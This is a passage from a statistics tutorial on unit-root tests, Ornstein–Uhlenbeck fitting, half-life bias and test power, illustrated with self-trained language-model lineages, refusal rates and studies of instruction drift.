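x(t) = a + φ₁x(t−1) + φ₂x(t−2) + ε(t)

Subtracting x(t−1) from both sides and rearranging gives

Δx(t) = a + (φ₁ + φ₂ − 1)x(t−1) − φ₂Δx(t−1) + ε(t)

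This is the Dickey–Fuller regression with one lagged change. A unit root now means φ₁ + φ₂ = 1, so the test still uses the coefficient on the previous level. If a score depends on p earlier scores, the regression needs p − 1 lagged changes. In long series, the critical values are the same as for the basic test.

Paparoditis and Politis (2013), in *The Asymptotic Size and Power of the Augmented Dickey-Fuller Test for a Unit Root*, prove that the augmented test works for a very wide range of disturbances, including many that follow nonlinear rules, as long as the number of lags grows slowly with the length of the series. In a finite series, however, too few lags can lead to many false rejections. The problem is worst when disturbances largely cancel themselves in the next generation, as happens with measurement noise. Haldrup and Jansson describe simulations with strong cancellation of this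 kind in which some corrected versions of the test, with a nominal size of 5 per cent, rejected a true unit root almost every time. The augmented test did better with many lags, but it still rejected a true unit root too often.

Too many lags cause the test to miss real reversion. Paparoditis and Politis trace this to an overlap between the terms of the regression. The last p changes add up to the difference between the latest score and the score p generations earlier. In a reverting series, that earlier score was probably close to the mean, so the sum of the changes is roughly the latest score's distance from the mean. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the level from the effect of the changes. For a reverting series of n generations and a large number of lags p, their formulas imply a typical t-ratio of about −√(n/p). With 100 generations and 12 lags, that is −2.9, almost exactly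 the critical value, so the test would miss the reversion about half the time.

Statisticians usually choose the number of lags with a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra terms. Haldrup and Jansson report that the two standard criteria, Akaike's and the Bayesian one, tend to give too few lags for this test. Adding lags as long as each new one is statistically significant gives better size but sometimes includes too many. Serena Ng and Pierre Perron modified Akaike's criterion for series that may have a unit root, with a penalty that accounts for the bias in the estimate of b.

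A short lineage allows few lags. Each added lag removes one pair from the start of the series, because that pair has no earlier change to go with it, and adds one coefficient to estimate. With eleven readings, a constant and no lags, the regression has eight degrees of freedom (the number of pairs minus the number of coefficients). One lag reduces this to six, two to four, three to two, and four to zero.

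### The GLS version

The basic test wastes information by estimating the level and the slope in one regression. In *Efficient Tests for an Autoregressive Unit Root*, Elliott, Rothenberg and Stock (1996) calculated the highest power any test could reach in a long series with normal disturbances. The Dickey–Fuller test comes very close to this limit when the mean is known. It falls well short when the analyst has to estimate the mean or a trend, mostly because of how it makes that estimate.

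Their remedy estimates the level separately by *generalised least squares* (GLS), which accounts for the correlation between successive scores. The analyst picks a value of ρ just below 1, usually 1 − 7/T for a series with a constant. She leaves the first score unchanged and replaces every later one by x(t) − ρx(t−1). She does the same to the constant, which becomes 1 for the first generation and 1 − ρ for the rest. Regressing the transformed scores on the transformed constant gives an estimate of the level. She subtracts this from the original scores and runs the Dickey–Fuller regression on the result without a constant, adding lags if necessary. For a series with a trend, she usually sets ρ to 1 − 13.5/T and subtracts a fitted line instead of a level.

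The resulting estimate of the level differs greatly from a plain average. In a series of 100 readings, the first receives 63 per cent of the weight. This makes sense if ρ is close to 1 and the series started near its long-run level, because later readings have had time to wander away from it. The plain average follows the series as it wanders, which makes a random walk look as if it were reverting, as described above. The GLS estimate follows it much less, so the 5 per cent threshold for the version with a constant is only about −1.94 in a long series.

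In the earlier working paper of the same title, Elliott, Rothenberg and Stock (1992) put the relative efficiency of their tests at 1.9 for a series with an unknown mean. The ordinary test would so need a series nearly twice as long to detect the same ρ half the time, and every additional reading requires another round of training.

The gain depends on the first score, because the theory assumes that the series starts within a limited distance of its level. Elliott and colleagues see no convincing way to avoid some assumption about the start when the level is unknown. The assumption is often modest in economics, but experiments with model lineages often start from an extreme on purpose, as the owl lineages did. An estimate weighted mostly toward such a start will be far from the long-run level, and the GLS test can then do worse than the ordinary one.

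Stata's *dfgls* command fits a linear trend by default. An analyst who expects a refusal rate to revert to a fixed level would have to add the option "notrend".

### A worked example

Liu's study of self-training, one of the continued lineages described earlier, contains a series short enough to test by hand. The main lineage began with GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. In each generation, the model wrote 3,000 texts of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) from the same 32 prompts, then trained on them for one pass. No human text was added after the start. Liu repeated the procedure with four other models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

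The study examined which features of language survive this process. In the GPT-2 lineage, connecting words such as "however" and "moreover" more than doubled in frequency over the ten rounds of training, while question marks fell by 92 per cent and passive constructions by 56 per cent. Liu argues that features requiring more layers of grammatical structure disappear faster. Across all five models, the correlation between structural depth and rate of decline was 0.54, but for GPT-2 alone it was 0.37 and not statistically significant. In a copy of GPT-2 trained instead on new human text at every generation, the correlation was close to zero.

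Liu also recorded the perplexity of each GPT-2 generation on its own text. *Perplexity* measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 means that it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, and the lowest possible value is 1. From generation 0 to generation 10, the readings were

41.2, 44.5, 40.1, 32.2, 25.2, 20.9, 18.8, 16.6, 14.8, 13.7, 13.1

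Liu did not test this series for a unit root. The results below are new calculations from the published readings.

| Generations | Version of the test | b | t-ratio | 5% critical value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | Constant | −0.08 | −0.83 | −3.23 |
| 1 to 10 | Constant | −0.19 | −3.98 | −3.29 |
| 1 to 10 | Constant and trend | −0.06 | −0.34 | −4.07 |
| 1 to 10 | GLS, constant | −0.21 | −1.70 | −1.94 (long series) |
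| 0 to 10 | Constant, one lagged change | −0.20 | −9.07 | −3.29 (approximate) |

With all eleven readings and a constant, the test does not come close to rejecting a unit root. The fitted line is Δx = −0.73 − 0.078x(t−1), which implies a long-run level of −9.4, an impossible value for perplexity. Without generation 0, the line becomes Δx = 1.33 − 0.191x(t−1), which implies a long-run level of 7.0, a possible value. The t-ratio is then well past the critical value, so the test rejects a unit root.

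#### How one generation reverses the result

Perplexity rises at the first step, from 41.2 to 44.5, although Liu describes its fall as monotonic. If perplexity reverted to a low level, it would be expected to fall a long way after a reading as high as 41.2. The line fitted to all eleven readings predicts a fall of 3.9 at this step, so the actual rise of 3.3 gives an error of 7.2. This error accounts for 60 per cent of the regression's sum of squared errors.

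Removing it makes the slope about two and a half times as steep, because no high reading now comes before a rise. The standard error falls by almost half, from 0.094 to 0.048, because the remaining points lie much closer to the line. Together these changes make the t-ratio nearly five times as large.

The first step could arguably be left out, because generation 0 had learned only from web text and the first round of training on its own samples may have had an effect that later rounds did not repeat. But the training procedure was the same at every step, unlike in the owl lineages, where generation zero trained on a different kind of data. Giving the first step its own term in the regression (a dummy variable) would not avoid the decision. As *Robust Inference in Autoregressions with Multiple Outliers* points out, a dummy variable in effect removes the observation, and the method assumes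 that the analyst already knows which observation is the outlier. If the analyst drops generation 0 only after seeing the first result, the test no longer has a 5 per cent chance of a false rejection.

#### The other versions disagree too

Even without generation 0, the rejection disappears once the regression includes a trend. Perplexity fell by as much as 7.9 in one early generation and by only 0.6 in the last. In the regression with a constant, the level accounts for this slowdown, since perplexity falls more slowly as it nears a floor. In the regression with a trend, the generation number accounts for about 70 per cent of the slowdown and the level for the rest. Because perplexity fell at each of these steps, the level and the generation number have a correlation of −0.96, and nine pairs are far too few to separate their effects.

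The GLS version also does not reject a unit root, even against the threshold for long series, which is too lenient for ten readings. It estimates the level at 24.7, but the perplexity fell below that value halfway through the series and kept falling.

Adding one lagged change gives the largest t-ratio of all. The first step has no earlier change, so adding the lag drops that step from the regression, and software that chooses the number of lags automatically could do this without the analyst noticing. The lag also fits the smoothness of the curve, in which each fall resembles the one before, and this leaves very small errors. But a t-ratio of −9 from nine pairs and three coefficients deserves little trust. The regression implies a long-run level of 13.8, which is higher than either of the last two readings, even though the series was still falling.

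## Fitting an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process and estimating a half-life

Rejecting a unit root with a Dickey–Fuller test does not establish how strongly a series is pulled back toward its mean. An evaluator who expects a refusal rate to return to its usual level will want to know whether that takes three generations or thirty. Researchers commonly estimate this by fitting a process with a parameter for the strength of the pull, then converting the fitted value into a half-life. In finance and evolutionary biology, the process is usually the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck (OU) process, which some researchers have begun to apply to language models.

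### The equation and its one-generation form

The OU process describes a score x that moves continuously in time:

dx = θ(μ − x)dt + σdW

In a very short time dt, the score moves towards μ by θdt times its distance from μ, while the random term σdW pushes it up or down. W is Brownian motion, θ is the speed of reversion per generation, and σ sets the size of the noise.

Without noise, a deviation from μ would shrink to a share e^−θ of itself in one generation. Noise that arrives early in the generation has also partly faded by the end of it. A disturbance that arrives a time s before the end keeps a share e^−θs of its size, and so a share e^−2θs of its variance. Adding up these variances over the whole generation gives σ²(1 − e^−2θ)/2θ. One generation later, then, the score is

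x(t+1) = μ + e^−θ(x(t) − μ) + ε(t+1), where ε has variance σ²(1 − e^−2θ)/2θ

An Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process sampled at unit time intervals is exactly the autoregression from earlier, with ρ = e^−θ. Its long-run variance is σ²/(2θ) and its half-life is (ln 2)/θ.

For the refusal rate with ρ = 0.8 and process noise of 2 points per generation, θ is 0.223, σ is 2.23 points, the half-life is 3.1 generations and the long-run standard deviation is 3.3 points, as before. Using 1 − ρ in place of θ is an easy mistake, and here it would give a half-life of 3.5 generations. The error is small when ρ is near 1 but grows as ρ falls.

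A lineage has nothing to measure between generations, so for evenly spaced readings the continuous equation adds little beyond new notation. It is more useful when the gaps between readings vary, because ρ over a gap of length Δ is e^−θΔ. Suppose a company's developers pull a behaviour back towards its mean at a steady rate in calendar time, with a half-life of six months. A deviation then keeps 79 per cent of its size between releases two months apart but only 25 per cent between releases a year apart, so no single ρ per release fits both. Calendar time may not be the right time scale, however, since most of the change may happen in the training for each release.

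### Regression and likelihood

The fit uses the same straight line as the Dickey–Fuller test. The analyst regresses each score on the one before it, takes the slope as her estimate of ρ, and divides the intercept by 1 − ρ to estimate μ. She estimates q, the variance of the process noise, from the variance of the residuals. From these she calculates θ = −ln ρ and σ² = 2θq/(1 − ρ²).

Most software maximises a likelihood instead, which usually leads to the same place. Given the previous score, the next one has a normal distribution, so the log-likelihood of n pairs is

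−(n/2) ln(2πq) − Σ[x(t) − μ − ρ(x(t−1) − μ)]²/2q

Only the sum of squares contains ρ and μ, so the values that minimise it also maximise the likelihood. *Bias in the Estimation of the Mean Reversion Parameter* (Yu, 2012) makes the same point for an OU process with a known mean. Switching from regression to likelihood therefore solves none of the problems below.

Some programs add a term for the first reading, treating it as a random draw from the long-run distribution, with variance σ²/2θ. This is a poor assumption for a lineage deliberately started at an extreme. The owl lineages started at 100 per cent, and treating that start as an ordinary fluctuation would tend to overestimate the long-run spread.

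A half-life estimated from a short series can change a lot when one generation is dropped. For Liu's perplexity series, the slopes found earlier imply a half-life of 8.5 generations with generation 0 included and 3.3 without it.

#### Negative estimates of ρ

The regression can also produce a negative slope ρ. No OU process corresponds to this, because e^−θ is positive for every real θ. A score with negative ρ tends to fall below μ after a reading above it, and vice versa. This could happen in a lineage if developers overcorrected each release for the faults of the last one, but the continuous pull towards μ in an OU process cannot carry the score past it.

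A program that allows only positive θ will fit such data by making θ as large as it can, and will report a half-life close to zero, which a reader could mistake for very strong reversion to a level. It is safer to report the estimate of ρ and leave the half-life blank.

### Why the estimate of ρ is too low

Least squares underestimates ρ in short series, mostly because the analyst doesn't know μ and has to measure deviations from the series' own average, as in the Dickey–Fuller test with a constant.

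The size of this effect takes only a few lines to derive. Let γ be the long-run variance of the score and v the variance of the average of n readings, which is roughly γ(1 + ρ)/((1 − ρ)n). If the analyst knew μ, the average product of successive deviations would be near ργ, the average squared deviation would be near γ, and their ratio would be near ρ. Measuring from the series' own average lowers both quantities by about v, so the ratio becomes

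(ργ − v)/(γ − v) ≈ ρ − (1 − ρ)v/γ = ρ − (1 + ρ)/n

Even when μ is known, the estimate of ρ is too low by about 2ρ/n on average, because it is a ratio of two random quantities that vary together. When μ is also estimated, the total shortfall is about (1 + 3ρ)/n. Maurice Kendall and, separately, F. H. C. Marriott and J. A. Pope published this result in 1954.

With 20 pairs and a true ρ of 0.9, the estimate is too low by 0.185 on average, which puts it at about 0.72. The half-life calculated from that average is 2.1 generations, but the true half-life is 6.6.

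The derivation fails for a random walk, which has no long-run variance. At ρ = 1 the formula gives an average estimate of 0.80 from 20 pairs, but an exact calculation with normal disturbances gives 0.77. In long series the average estimate falls below 1 by about 5.4/n, compared with 4/n in the formula. So for a refusal rate with no level to return to, the average estimate would imply a half-life of about 2.6 generations. The table shows the average estimate of ρ, with the half-life it implies in brackets. The two middle columns use the approximate formula, and the last uses the exact calculation.

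| Pairs | True ρ = 0.8 (half-life 3.1) | True ρ = 0.9 (half-life 6.6) | Random walk (no half-life) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 (0.9) | 0.53 (1.1) | 0.59 (1.3) |
| 20 | 0.63 (1.5) | 0.72 (2.1) | 0.77 (2.6) |
| 50 | 0.73 (2.2) | 0.83 (3.6) | 0.90 (6.5) |
| 100 | 0.77 (2.6) | 0.86 (4.7) | 0.95 (12.9) |

For a random walk, the implied half-life is about an eighth of the length of the series, so doubling the length of a wandering lineage would roughly double its apparent half-life. Half-life estimates that keep growing as more data come in are a reason to doubt that there is a half-life at all.

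Individual estimates also vary a lot around these averages. According to the table in Fuller's 1976 book, the middle 90 per cent of estimates from random walks with 25 pairs lie between 0.50 and 1.00, which correspond to half-lives of one generation and infinity. When reversion is fast, many estimates fall below zero, where no OU process fits. With ten pairs and a true ρ of 0.3, the average estimate is about 0.11 and the standard deviation about 0.30, so more than a third of such series would have no OU fit.

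#### The speed of reversion and the long-run spread

Because θ = −ln ρ, an estimate of ρ that is too low makes the estimate of θ too high. Tang and Chen (2009), in *Parameter estimation and bias correction for diffusion processes*, derived the bias for an OU process with an unknown mean. When reversion is slow, their formulas imply that the estimate exceeds the true θ by about 4/T on average, where T is the time the series covers. This excess hardly depends on θ, so the relative error is largest for the slowest processes. Over 20 generations the excess is about 0.2, so a lineage with θ = 0.1 would seem to revert three times as fast as it does, and one with θ = 0.01 about twenty times as fast. The approximation gets worse as θ nears zero, where Yu calls the performance of Tang and Chen's formula unsatisfactory.

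More frequent measurement does not help. Yu simulated three years of daily readings, 756 in all, from processes whose mean the analyst knew. When the true θ was 1 per year, the estimates were too high by about 0.46 on average. A formula for an unbroken record of the same three years gives almost the same error, so the series was too short in years however many readings it held. An evaluator who scored ten checkpoints within every round of training would likewise end up with many more readings but no more generations. (The checkpoints would probably follow a different rule anyway, since the data stay the same within a round.)

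The estimates of μ and σ have little bias by comparison. But the long-run spread depends on θ, so its estimate is biased too. With a true ρ of 0.9, the long-run standard deviation is 2.29 times that of one generation's noise, whereas an estimate of 0.715 implies a multiple of 1.43. Alarm limits set from the fitted process would be more than a third too narrow, and ordinary fluctuations would trigger false alarms.

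### Correcting the estimate

The bias depends on the true ρ in a known way, so an analyst can correct for it. For each candidate ρ, she simulates many series of the same length as the observed one, runs the regression on each, and records the median estimate. She then chooses the ρ whose median matches the estimate from the observed series.

Tanizaki (2000), in *Bias Correction of OLSE in the Regression Model with Lagged Dependent Variables*, corrected the estimate of ρ by simulating 10,000 series of 20 readings at each value of ρ. If a regression with a constant gives 0.5, the corrected estimate is 0.642, which raises the half-life from 1 generation to 1.6. If the regression also includes a trend, the corrected estimate is 0.806 and the half-life is 3.2 generations. Anyone who reports the raw estimate therefore has to state which regression produced it.

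An analyst could match the average estimate instead of the median, and Tanizaki gives 0.673 for that version with a constant. The median is better for half-lives because a higher ρ always means a longer half-life. A median-unbiased estimate of ρ therefore gives a median-unbiased half-life, which is as likely to be too long as too short. The same is not generally true of averages, and the average half-life is infinite if even a few estimates reach 1.

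*Exactly Median-Unbiased Estimation of First Order Autoregressive/Unit Root Models* (Andrews, 1993) introduced an exact median-unbiased correction for the estimate of the autoregressive coefficient ρ when the disturbances are independent and normal. The correction allows ρ to equal 1, so a high enough raw estimate is corrected to exactly 1, which gives no finite half-life. With 20 pairs of consecutive observations and a constant in the regression, this happens once the raw estimate reaches roughly 0.8.

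*Efficiency Tradeoffs in Estimating the Linear Trend Plus Noise Model* (Falk and Roy, 2006) compared least squares with Andrews's estimator on simulated series of 100 readings, using regressions with a trend. The average least-squares estimate of ρ was 0.900 for random walks and 0.894 for series with a true ρ of 0.98. These estimates imply half-lives of 6.6 and 6.2 periods, but a random walk has no half-life and the true half-life of the other series is 34 periods. The medians of Andrews's estimator were 0.999 and 0.980. Its average squared error was less than half that of least squares in both cases, so here the correction did not reduce precision.

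Falk and Roy then used each estimate of ρ to estimate the slope of the trend line. When the true ρ was between 0.80 and 0.95, the biased least-squares estimate gave slightly better slope estimates than the corrected one. An evaluator who mainly cares whether a score is rising may do just as well without the correction.

Andrews and Chen (1994), in *Approximately Median-Unbiased Estimation of Autoregressive Models*, extended the method to series that depend on several of their own earlier values and applied it to American economic data. For most series, it estimated substantially more persistence than least squares had. In one well-known collection, the corrected estimate was a unit root for eight of the fourteen series.

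### Intervals that can include a unit root

A corrected estimate from a short series is still uncertain, and the usual interval of two standard errors either side fails when ρ is near 1, for the same reasons that Student's distribution fails in the Dickey–Fuller test. An ordinary bootstrap also fails because it simulates new series from the fitted ρ, and if that estimate is too low, the simulated series revert too fast.

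An analyst can build a confidence interval for ρ by testing every candidate value and keeping those that the data do not reject. James Stock did this in 1991 using the Dickey–Fuller t-ratio. When ρ is near 1 and the series is long, the distribution of the t-ratio depends almost entirely on T(1 − ρ), where T is the number of observations, so one set of simulated curves works for series of any reasonable length. The analyst finds the observed t-ratio on the curves and reads off the values of T(1 − ρ) that could plausibly have produced it.

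Bruce Hansen's 1999 grid bootstrap replaces the curves with simulations built from the analyst's own data. The analyst takes a grid of candidate values for ρ, say 0.50, 0.51 and so on to a little above 1. For each candidate, she simulates many series with that ρ, drawing the disturbances from her residuals, and records how many standard errors each series' estimate falls from the candidate. The candidate stays in the interval if the distance for her actual estimate lies within the middle 90 per cent of the simulated distances. Crump (2008) notes that in long series this gives the right coverage whether or not the process is highly persistent. It is harder to know how well the method works with ten residuals to draw from.

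Converting any such interval to half-lives makes it very lopsided. A range for ρ of 0.7 to 0.95 gives half-lives of 1.9 to 13.5 generations. If the upper end rises to 0.99, the longest half-life is 69 generations, and at 1 it is infinite. When the Dickey–Fuller test fails to reject a unit root, an interval built from the same t-ratio will normally contain 1. The full set of eleven perplexity readings from Liu therefore puts no upper limit on the half-life, even though the fitted value is 8.5 generations.

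### Half-lives of exchange rates

Economists long argued about the half-life of deviations from *purchasing power parity*, the theory that a basket of goods should cost the same in two countries once converted into one currency. The theory implies that the real exchange rate, which measures these deviations, should revert to a fixed level. Kenneth Rogoff's 1996 review of the evidence described a remarkable consensus that the half-life is three to five years. He found this puzzling because real exchange rates move so much from month to month that monetary and financial shocks seemed the likely cause, but the effects of such shocks should fade much sooner, as prices and wages adjust.

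Many of the studies behind the consensus of three to five years ran a least-squares autoregression and reported the half-life without a confidence interval. Yin-Wong Cheung and Kon Lai later added bootstrap intervals, but these were not valid if the real exchange rate had a unit root, and in short samples they were too low even if it did not. In 2002 Christian Murray and David Papell re-estimated the half-lives using median-unbiased methods. Their central estimates were still broadly in line with the consensus, but the intervals were so wide that Murray and Papell thought studies of one exchange rate at a time provided virtually no information about the size of the half-life.

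Barbara Rossi reached a similar result in 2005, using confidence intervals for the half-life designed for highly persistent series. For most currencies the lower limit was between four and eight quarters, short enough to fit the usual explanation that prices adjust slowly. The upper limit was infinite for every currency. The puzzle depended on treating a half-life of three to five years as established, but the data were compatible with anything from a year or two to no reversion at all.

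These economists had about a hundred quarterly readings, starting when the major currencies began to float in 1973. If the half-life is four years, those readings span about six half-lives. A lineage of 20 generations spans that many only if its half-life is about three generations. Most published lineages are shorter than 20 generations, so a half-life estimated from one of them and reported without a confidence interval deserves even less trust than the early exchange-rate figures.

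### False support for OU models in biology

Evolutionary biologists model a trait such as body size as a random walk if it wanders as species diverge, and as an OU process if natural selection pulls it towards an optimum. In *A cautionary note on the use of Ornstein Uhlenbeck models in macroevolutionary studies* (2016), Natalie Cooper and colleagues found that likelihood ratio tests often favoured the OU model when a simpler one had generated the data, and that many published studies used data sets small enough to have this problem. Very small errors in the data could also greatly affect the conclusions.

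A likelihood ratio test rejects the simpler of two models if the other improves the fit by more than a standard threshold. That threshold relies on assumptions that fail when the simpler model has a unit root, as a random walk does. In a single long series, comparing an OU process with a random walk that may have a trend amounts to checking whether the Dickey–Fuller t-ratio is below −1.96, but the correct critical value is −2.86. Using −1.96 would wrongly classify about three in ten random walks without a trend as mean-reverting. This figure does not apply to biology, because species on an evolutionary tree are related in more complicated ways than generations in a chain, but it is just as tempting there to trust the standard threshold.

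Cooper and colleagues recommend simulating data from the fitted models and comparing the results with the real data. For a lineage, the analyst can reuse the random walks she simulated to set a Dickey–Fuller threshold. She fits an OU process to each one and counts how many show reversion at least as strong as the real lineage does.

### Restoring forces within conversations

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) fitted the Dickey–Fuller regression to the behaviour of language models, but did not use it as a unit-root test. Their series ran over the turns of a conversation with one unchanged model. They wanted to know whether a model keeps moving further from its instructions as a conversation grows, or settles at some distance from them.

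In one experiment, the models had to keep rewriting a passage in exactly three bullet points with a formal tone, while later instructions asked for a more conversational style or a personal anecdote. Each conversation had eight turns. At every turn the researchers compared the probabilities that the tested model gave to possible next tokens with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1. They recorded the gap as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Then they fitted

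ΔD(t) = a + bD(t)

and took a negative b as a sign of a restoring force, with an equilibrium at −a/b. All six estimates of b were negative, three from ordinary runs and three from runs in which the researchers restated the goal partway through.

A negative b by itself is weak evidence of mean reversion, because random walks nearly always produce one when the regression has a constant. Over eight turns, which give seven changes, a random walk has an average b of about −0.53.

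Dongre and colleagues do not report t-ratios, but these can be reconstructed from the published figures. They list a rank correlation between D and ΔD for each fit, and all six values are possible with seven pairs, which suggests that each regression used seven. If so, each t-ratio can be calculated from R², the share of variance that the line explains. The last column of the table assumes seven pairs.

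| Model and condition | b | Implied ρ | Inferred t-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, ordinary | −0.96 | 0.04 | −2.2 |
| GPT-4.1, reminders | −1.25 | −0.25 | −2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ordinary | −1.05 | −0.05 | −2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, reminders | −1.01 | −0.01 | −1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | −1.43 | −0.43 | −3.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reminders | −2.44 | −1.44 | −2.4 |

MacKinnon's curve, extrapolated well outside the range of lengths he simulated, gives a 5 per cent critical value of about −3.48 for seven pairs. Only the ordinary run of Llama-3.1-8B passes it. Five of the six values of ρ are negative, so an OU process could describe only the first row. In the last row, ρ = −1.44, so a deviation from the equilibrium changes sign at every turn and grows by 44 per cent each time. The model would therefore swing ever more widely around the estimated equilibrium of 17.6, whereas the theory that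 Dongre and colleagues propose requires deviations to shrink.

They defend the result with a bootstrap, in which they resampled whole conversations and refitted the line each time. The 95 per cent interval for b was entirely negative in every setting. This is good evidence that other conversations of the same kind would also give a negative b. But the bootstrap can't remove the bias, because every resampled conversation is as short as the original, and a collection of eight-turn random walks would very probably pass the same check.

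The data lean towards reversion. All six slopes are steeper than a random walk of this length would give on average, and five of the six t-ratios are more negative than −1.6, the median for a long random walk. Independent noise around a fixed level, with almost nothing carried over from one turn to the next, would produce a slope near −1. That would be compatible with the claim that divergence stays bounded, but these regressions give little sign of a restoring force acting on a persistent deviation, which is a separate claim. The reminder runs are harder to interpret because the researchers themselves reduced the divergence at chosen turns. The text of the paper describes the rank correlations as below −0.7, but the published values include −0.32 and −0.54.

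### Assuming the process without fitting it

Other work takes OU dynamics as its starting point. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, describe a framework for software agents that have to keep to written rules. Their drift score D combines the share of rules an agent breaks with a measure of how far its actions depart from a reference session, and it lies between 0 and 1. They assume that it follows

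dD = (α − γD)dt + σdW

This is the OU process with θ = γ and μ = α/γ. The paper proves several results from it, including a bound on how often D strays far above its mean. Its design rule is that the recovery rate γ should exceed the natural drift rate α, which keeps the long-run average of D below 1.

The proofs hold if the drift equation does. Bhardwaj and colleagues state that they took the drift dynamics from earlier work and did not test them, and none of the paper's experiments estimates α, γ or σ. The paper's main results, on how often agents that share a model fail together, do not depend on the drift equation.

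The design rule would also be hard to fail, because any score confined between 0 and 1, even one that wanders freely, averages below 1 unless it stays at 1 permanently. The bound on large excursions is more demanding of the data because it depends on γ/σ². If an operator estimated γ by regression from a 20-turn session, the estimate would be about 0.2 per turn too high when recovery is slow, and the calculated bound would make large excursions look rarer than they are.

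## Why power is low when reversion is weak or the run is short

A Dickey–Fuller test detects mean reversion by showing that b = −(1 − ρ) is below zero. If ρ is close to 1, b is close to zero, and such a small effect is hard to detect in noisy data. Suppose a refusal rate has process noise of 2 points per generation and a half-life of 20 generations, so that ρ is 0.966. In the long run, its typical distance from μ is 7.7 points. From that distance, reversion moves it back by only 0.26 points on average in the next generation, while noise typically moves it 2 points in either direction.

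The square of this typical pull, divided by the variance of the noise, is (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), which is 0.017 here. The squared t-ratio grows by about that much with each generation. After T generations, a typical t-ratio is therefore

t ≈ −√[T(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)]

By this formula, the t-ratio would take about 470 generations to reach the critical value of −2.86. The actual number is closer to 390 because the estimate of ρ is biased downward, which makes the t-ratio more negative.

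A short run may also end before the series returns to its long-run level. If this refusal rate starts at a typical distance from μ, it is more likely than not to stay on the same side of μ for ten generations. The test measures deviations from the average of those ten generations, which may then be far from μ. By contrast, a score with a half-life of one generation crosses its long-run level every three generations on average, so ten generations will usually show several returns.

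### The scaled distance

When ρ is close to 1, 1 + ρ is close to 2, and the formula above becomes −√(c/2), where

c = T(1 − ρ)

The *scaled distance* from a unit root is the number of generations multiplied by 1 − ρ. It is 2 for 20 generations with ρ = 0.9, 100 generations with ρ = 0.98 and 200 generations with ρ = 0.99, so the test has about the same power in all three cases.

Nielsen (2007), in *A Tuning Parameter Free Nearly Optimal Test of the Autoregressive Unit Root*, traces this way of measuring distance to two 1987 papers, one by Peter Phillips and one by Chan and Wei. The theory keeps c fixed as the series gets longer, so ρ moves closer to 1 and the problem stays equally hard. If ρ stayed fixed, the power of any reasonable test would eventually be almost 100 per cent, and comparing tests on long series would show almost no difference between them.

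Elliott and colleagues calculated the power of several 5 per cent tests in this way. The figures below are for long series that start at their long-run level. The "best test" columns give the highest power any test can reach with a single series and normal disturbances, provided that adding a constant (or a trend line) to all the scores doesn't change the test's result. The GLS version of the Dickey–Fuller test comes within about one percentage point of this limit.

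| c | Ordinary test, constant | Best test, constant | Ordinary test, trend | Best test, trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% | 32% | 9% | 10% |
| 10 | 31% | 76% | 19% | 27% |
| 20 | 85% | 100% | 61% | 81% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 99% |

With a constant, the best test reaches 50 per cent power at c = 7, while the ordinary test needs a c 1.91 times as large, or about 13.4. With a trend, the best test reaches 50 per cent power at c = 13.5 and the ordinary test at about 16.9. Interpolation between the published values suggests that, with a constant, the ordinary test reaches 80 per cent power at a c of about 19 and the best test at a little under 11.

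For slow reversion, c is about 0.69 times the number of half-lives in the run. The run therefore has to cover about 19 half-lives for the ordinary test to have an even chance of detecting reversion, and about 10 for the best test. The exchange-rate series described earlier covered about six half-lives if the half-life was four years. That makes c about 4.2, so the ordinary test would detect the reversion less than one time in eight. A lineage of 20 generations with ρ = 0.9 has a c of 2, so the ordinary test's power is between its size of 5 per cent and the 12 per cent for c = 5.

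### How many generations one lineage needs

Dividing the required c by 1 − ρ gives the number of generations.

| Half-life in generations | ρ | Ordinary test, half power | Best test, half power | Ordinary test, 80% power | Ordinary test with trend, half power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 27 | 14 | 38 | 34 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 46 | 24 | 65 | 58 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 104 | 54 | 147 | 131 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 200 | 105 | 284 | 252 |
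| 20 | 0.97 | 393 | 205 | 558 | 496 |

None of the retrained language-model lineages described earlier went beyond 20 generations. With 20 generations, the ordinary test has 50% power only if the half-life is about 0.6 generations or less. With 50 generations, the half-life can be up to about 2.2. The refusal rate with ρ = 0.8 reverts fairly fast, with a half-life of 3.1 generations, but the test would still need 67 generations to reach 50% power.

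#### Very short half-lives

The first row or two of the table are rough because the theory behind it assumes that ρ is close to 1. A better approximation puts the estimated ρ into the formula for the t-ratio and replaces T with the degrees of freedom, n − 2 for n pairs. With 20 pairs and a critical value of −3.02, the test rejects a unit root if the estimate of ρ is below about 0.33. Estimates are usually biased downward by about (1 + 3ρ)/n, so roughly half of them will fall below 0.33 if the true ρ is 0.44, which is a half-life of 0.8 generations. For a half-life of one generation, the same calculation gives about 23 generations rather than 27.

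With ten pairs, the test rejects a unit root only if the estimate of ρ is below about −0.13. Even when a score carries nothing over from one generation to the next (ρ = 0), the estimate averages about −0.1, so the test would fail to reject slightly more than half the time. By this reckoning, the ordinary test has a less than even chance of rejecting a unit root in a lineage with ten retrainings, for any ρ between 0 and 1. An analyst should therefore expect it not to reject, even if the score reverts quickly.

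#### Information from outside the series

The limit on the best test applies when the analyst has only the scores. Haldrup and Jansson describe a way past it that Bruce Hansen proposed in 1995. The analyst adds to the regression a second series that is known to be stationary and is correlated with the disturbances. This series explains part of the noise, which makes a weak pull easier to detect. They report that the gain in power can be appreciable if the correlation is strong.

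Model lineages may offer such a series. If one generation's training data happens to contain more refusals than the model that wrote it would produce on average, the next model will probably refuse more often. An evaluator could record this excess at every generation. It is a good candidate because sampling error should not build up over time. The total share of refusals in the data would be a poor choice because it follows the model's own behaviour, so it wanders whenever that behaviour does.

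### Measuring more often within a generation

Extra checkpoints within each round of training do little for half-life estimates, and they add little power either when reversion is slow, because the score has less time to revert between readings. With m readings per generation, the persistence from one reading to the next is the mth root of ρ, and the scaled distance becomes

c = mT(1 − ρ^(1/m))

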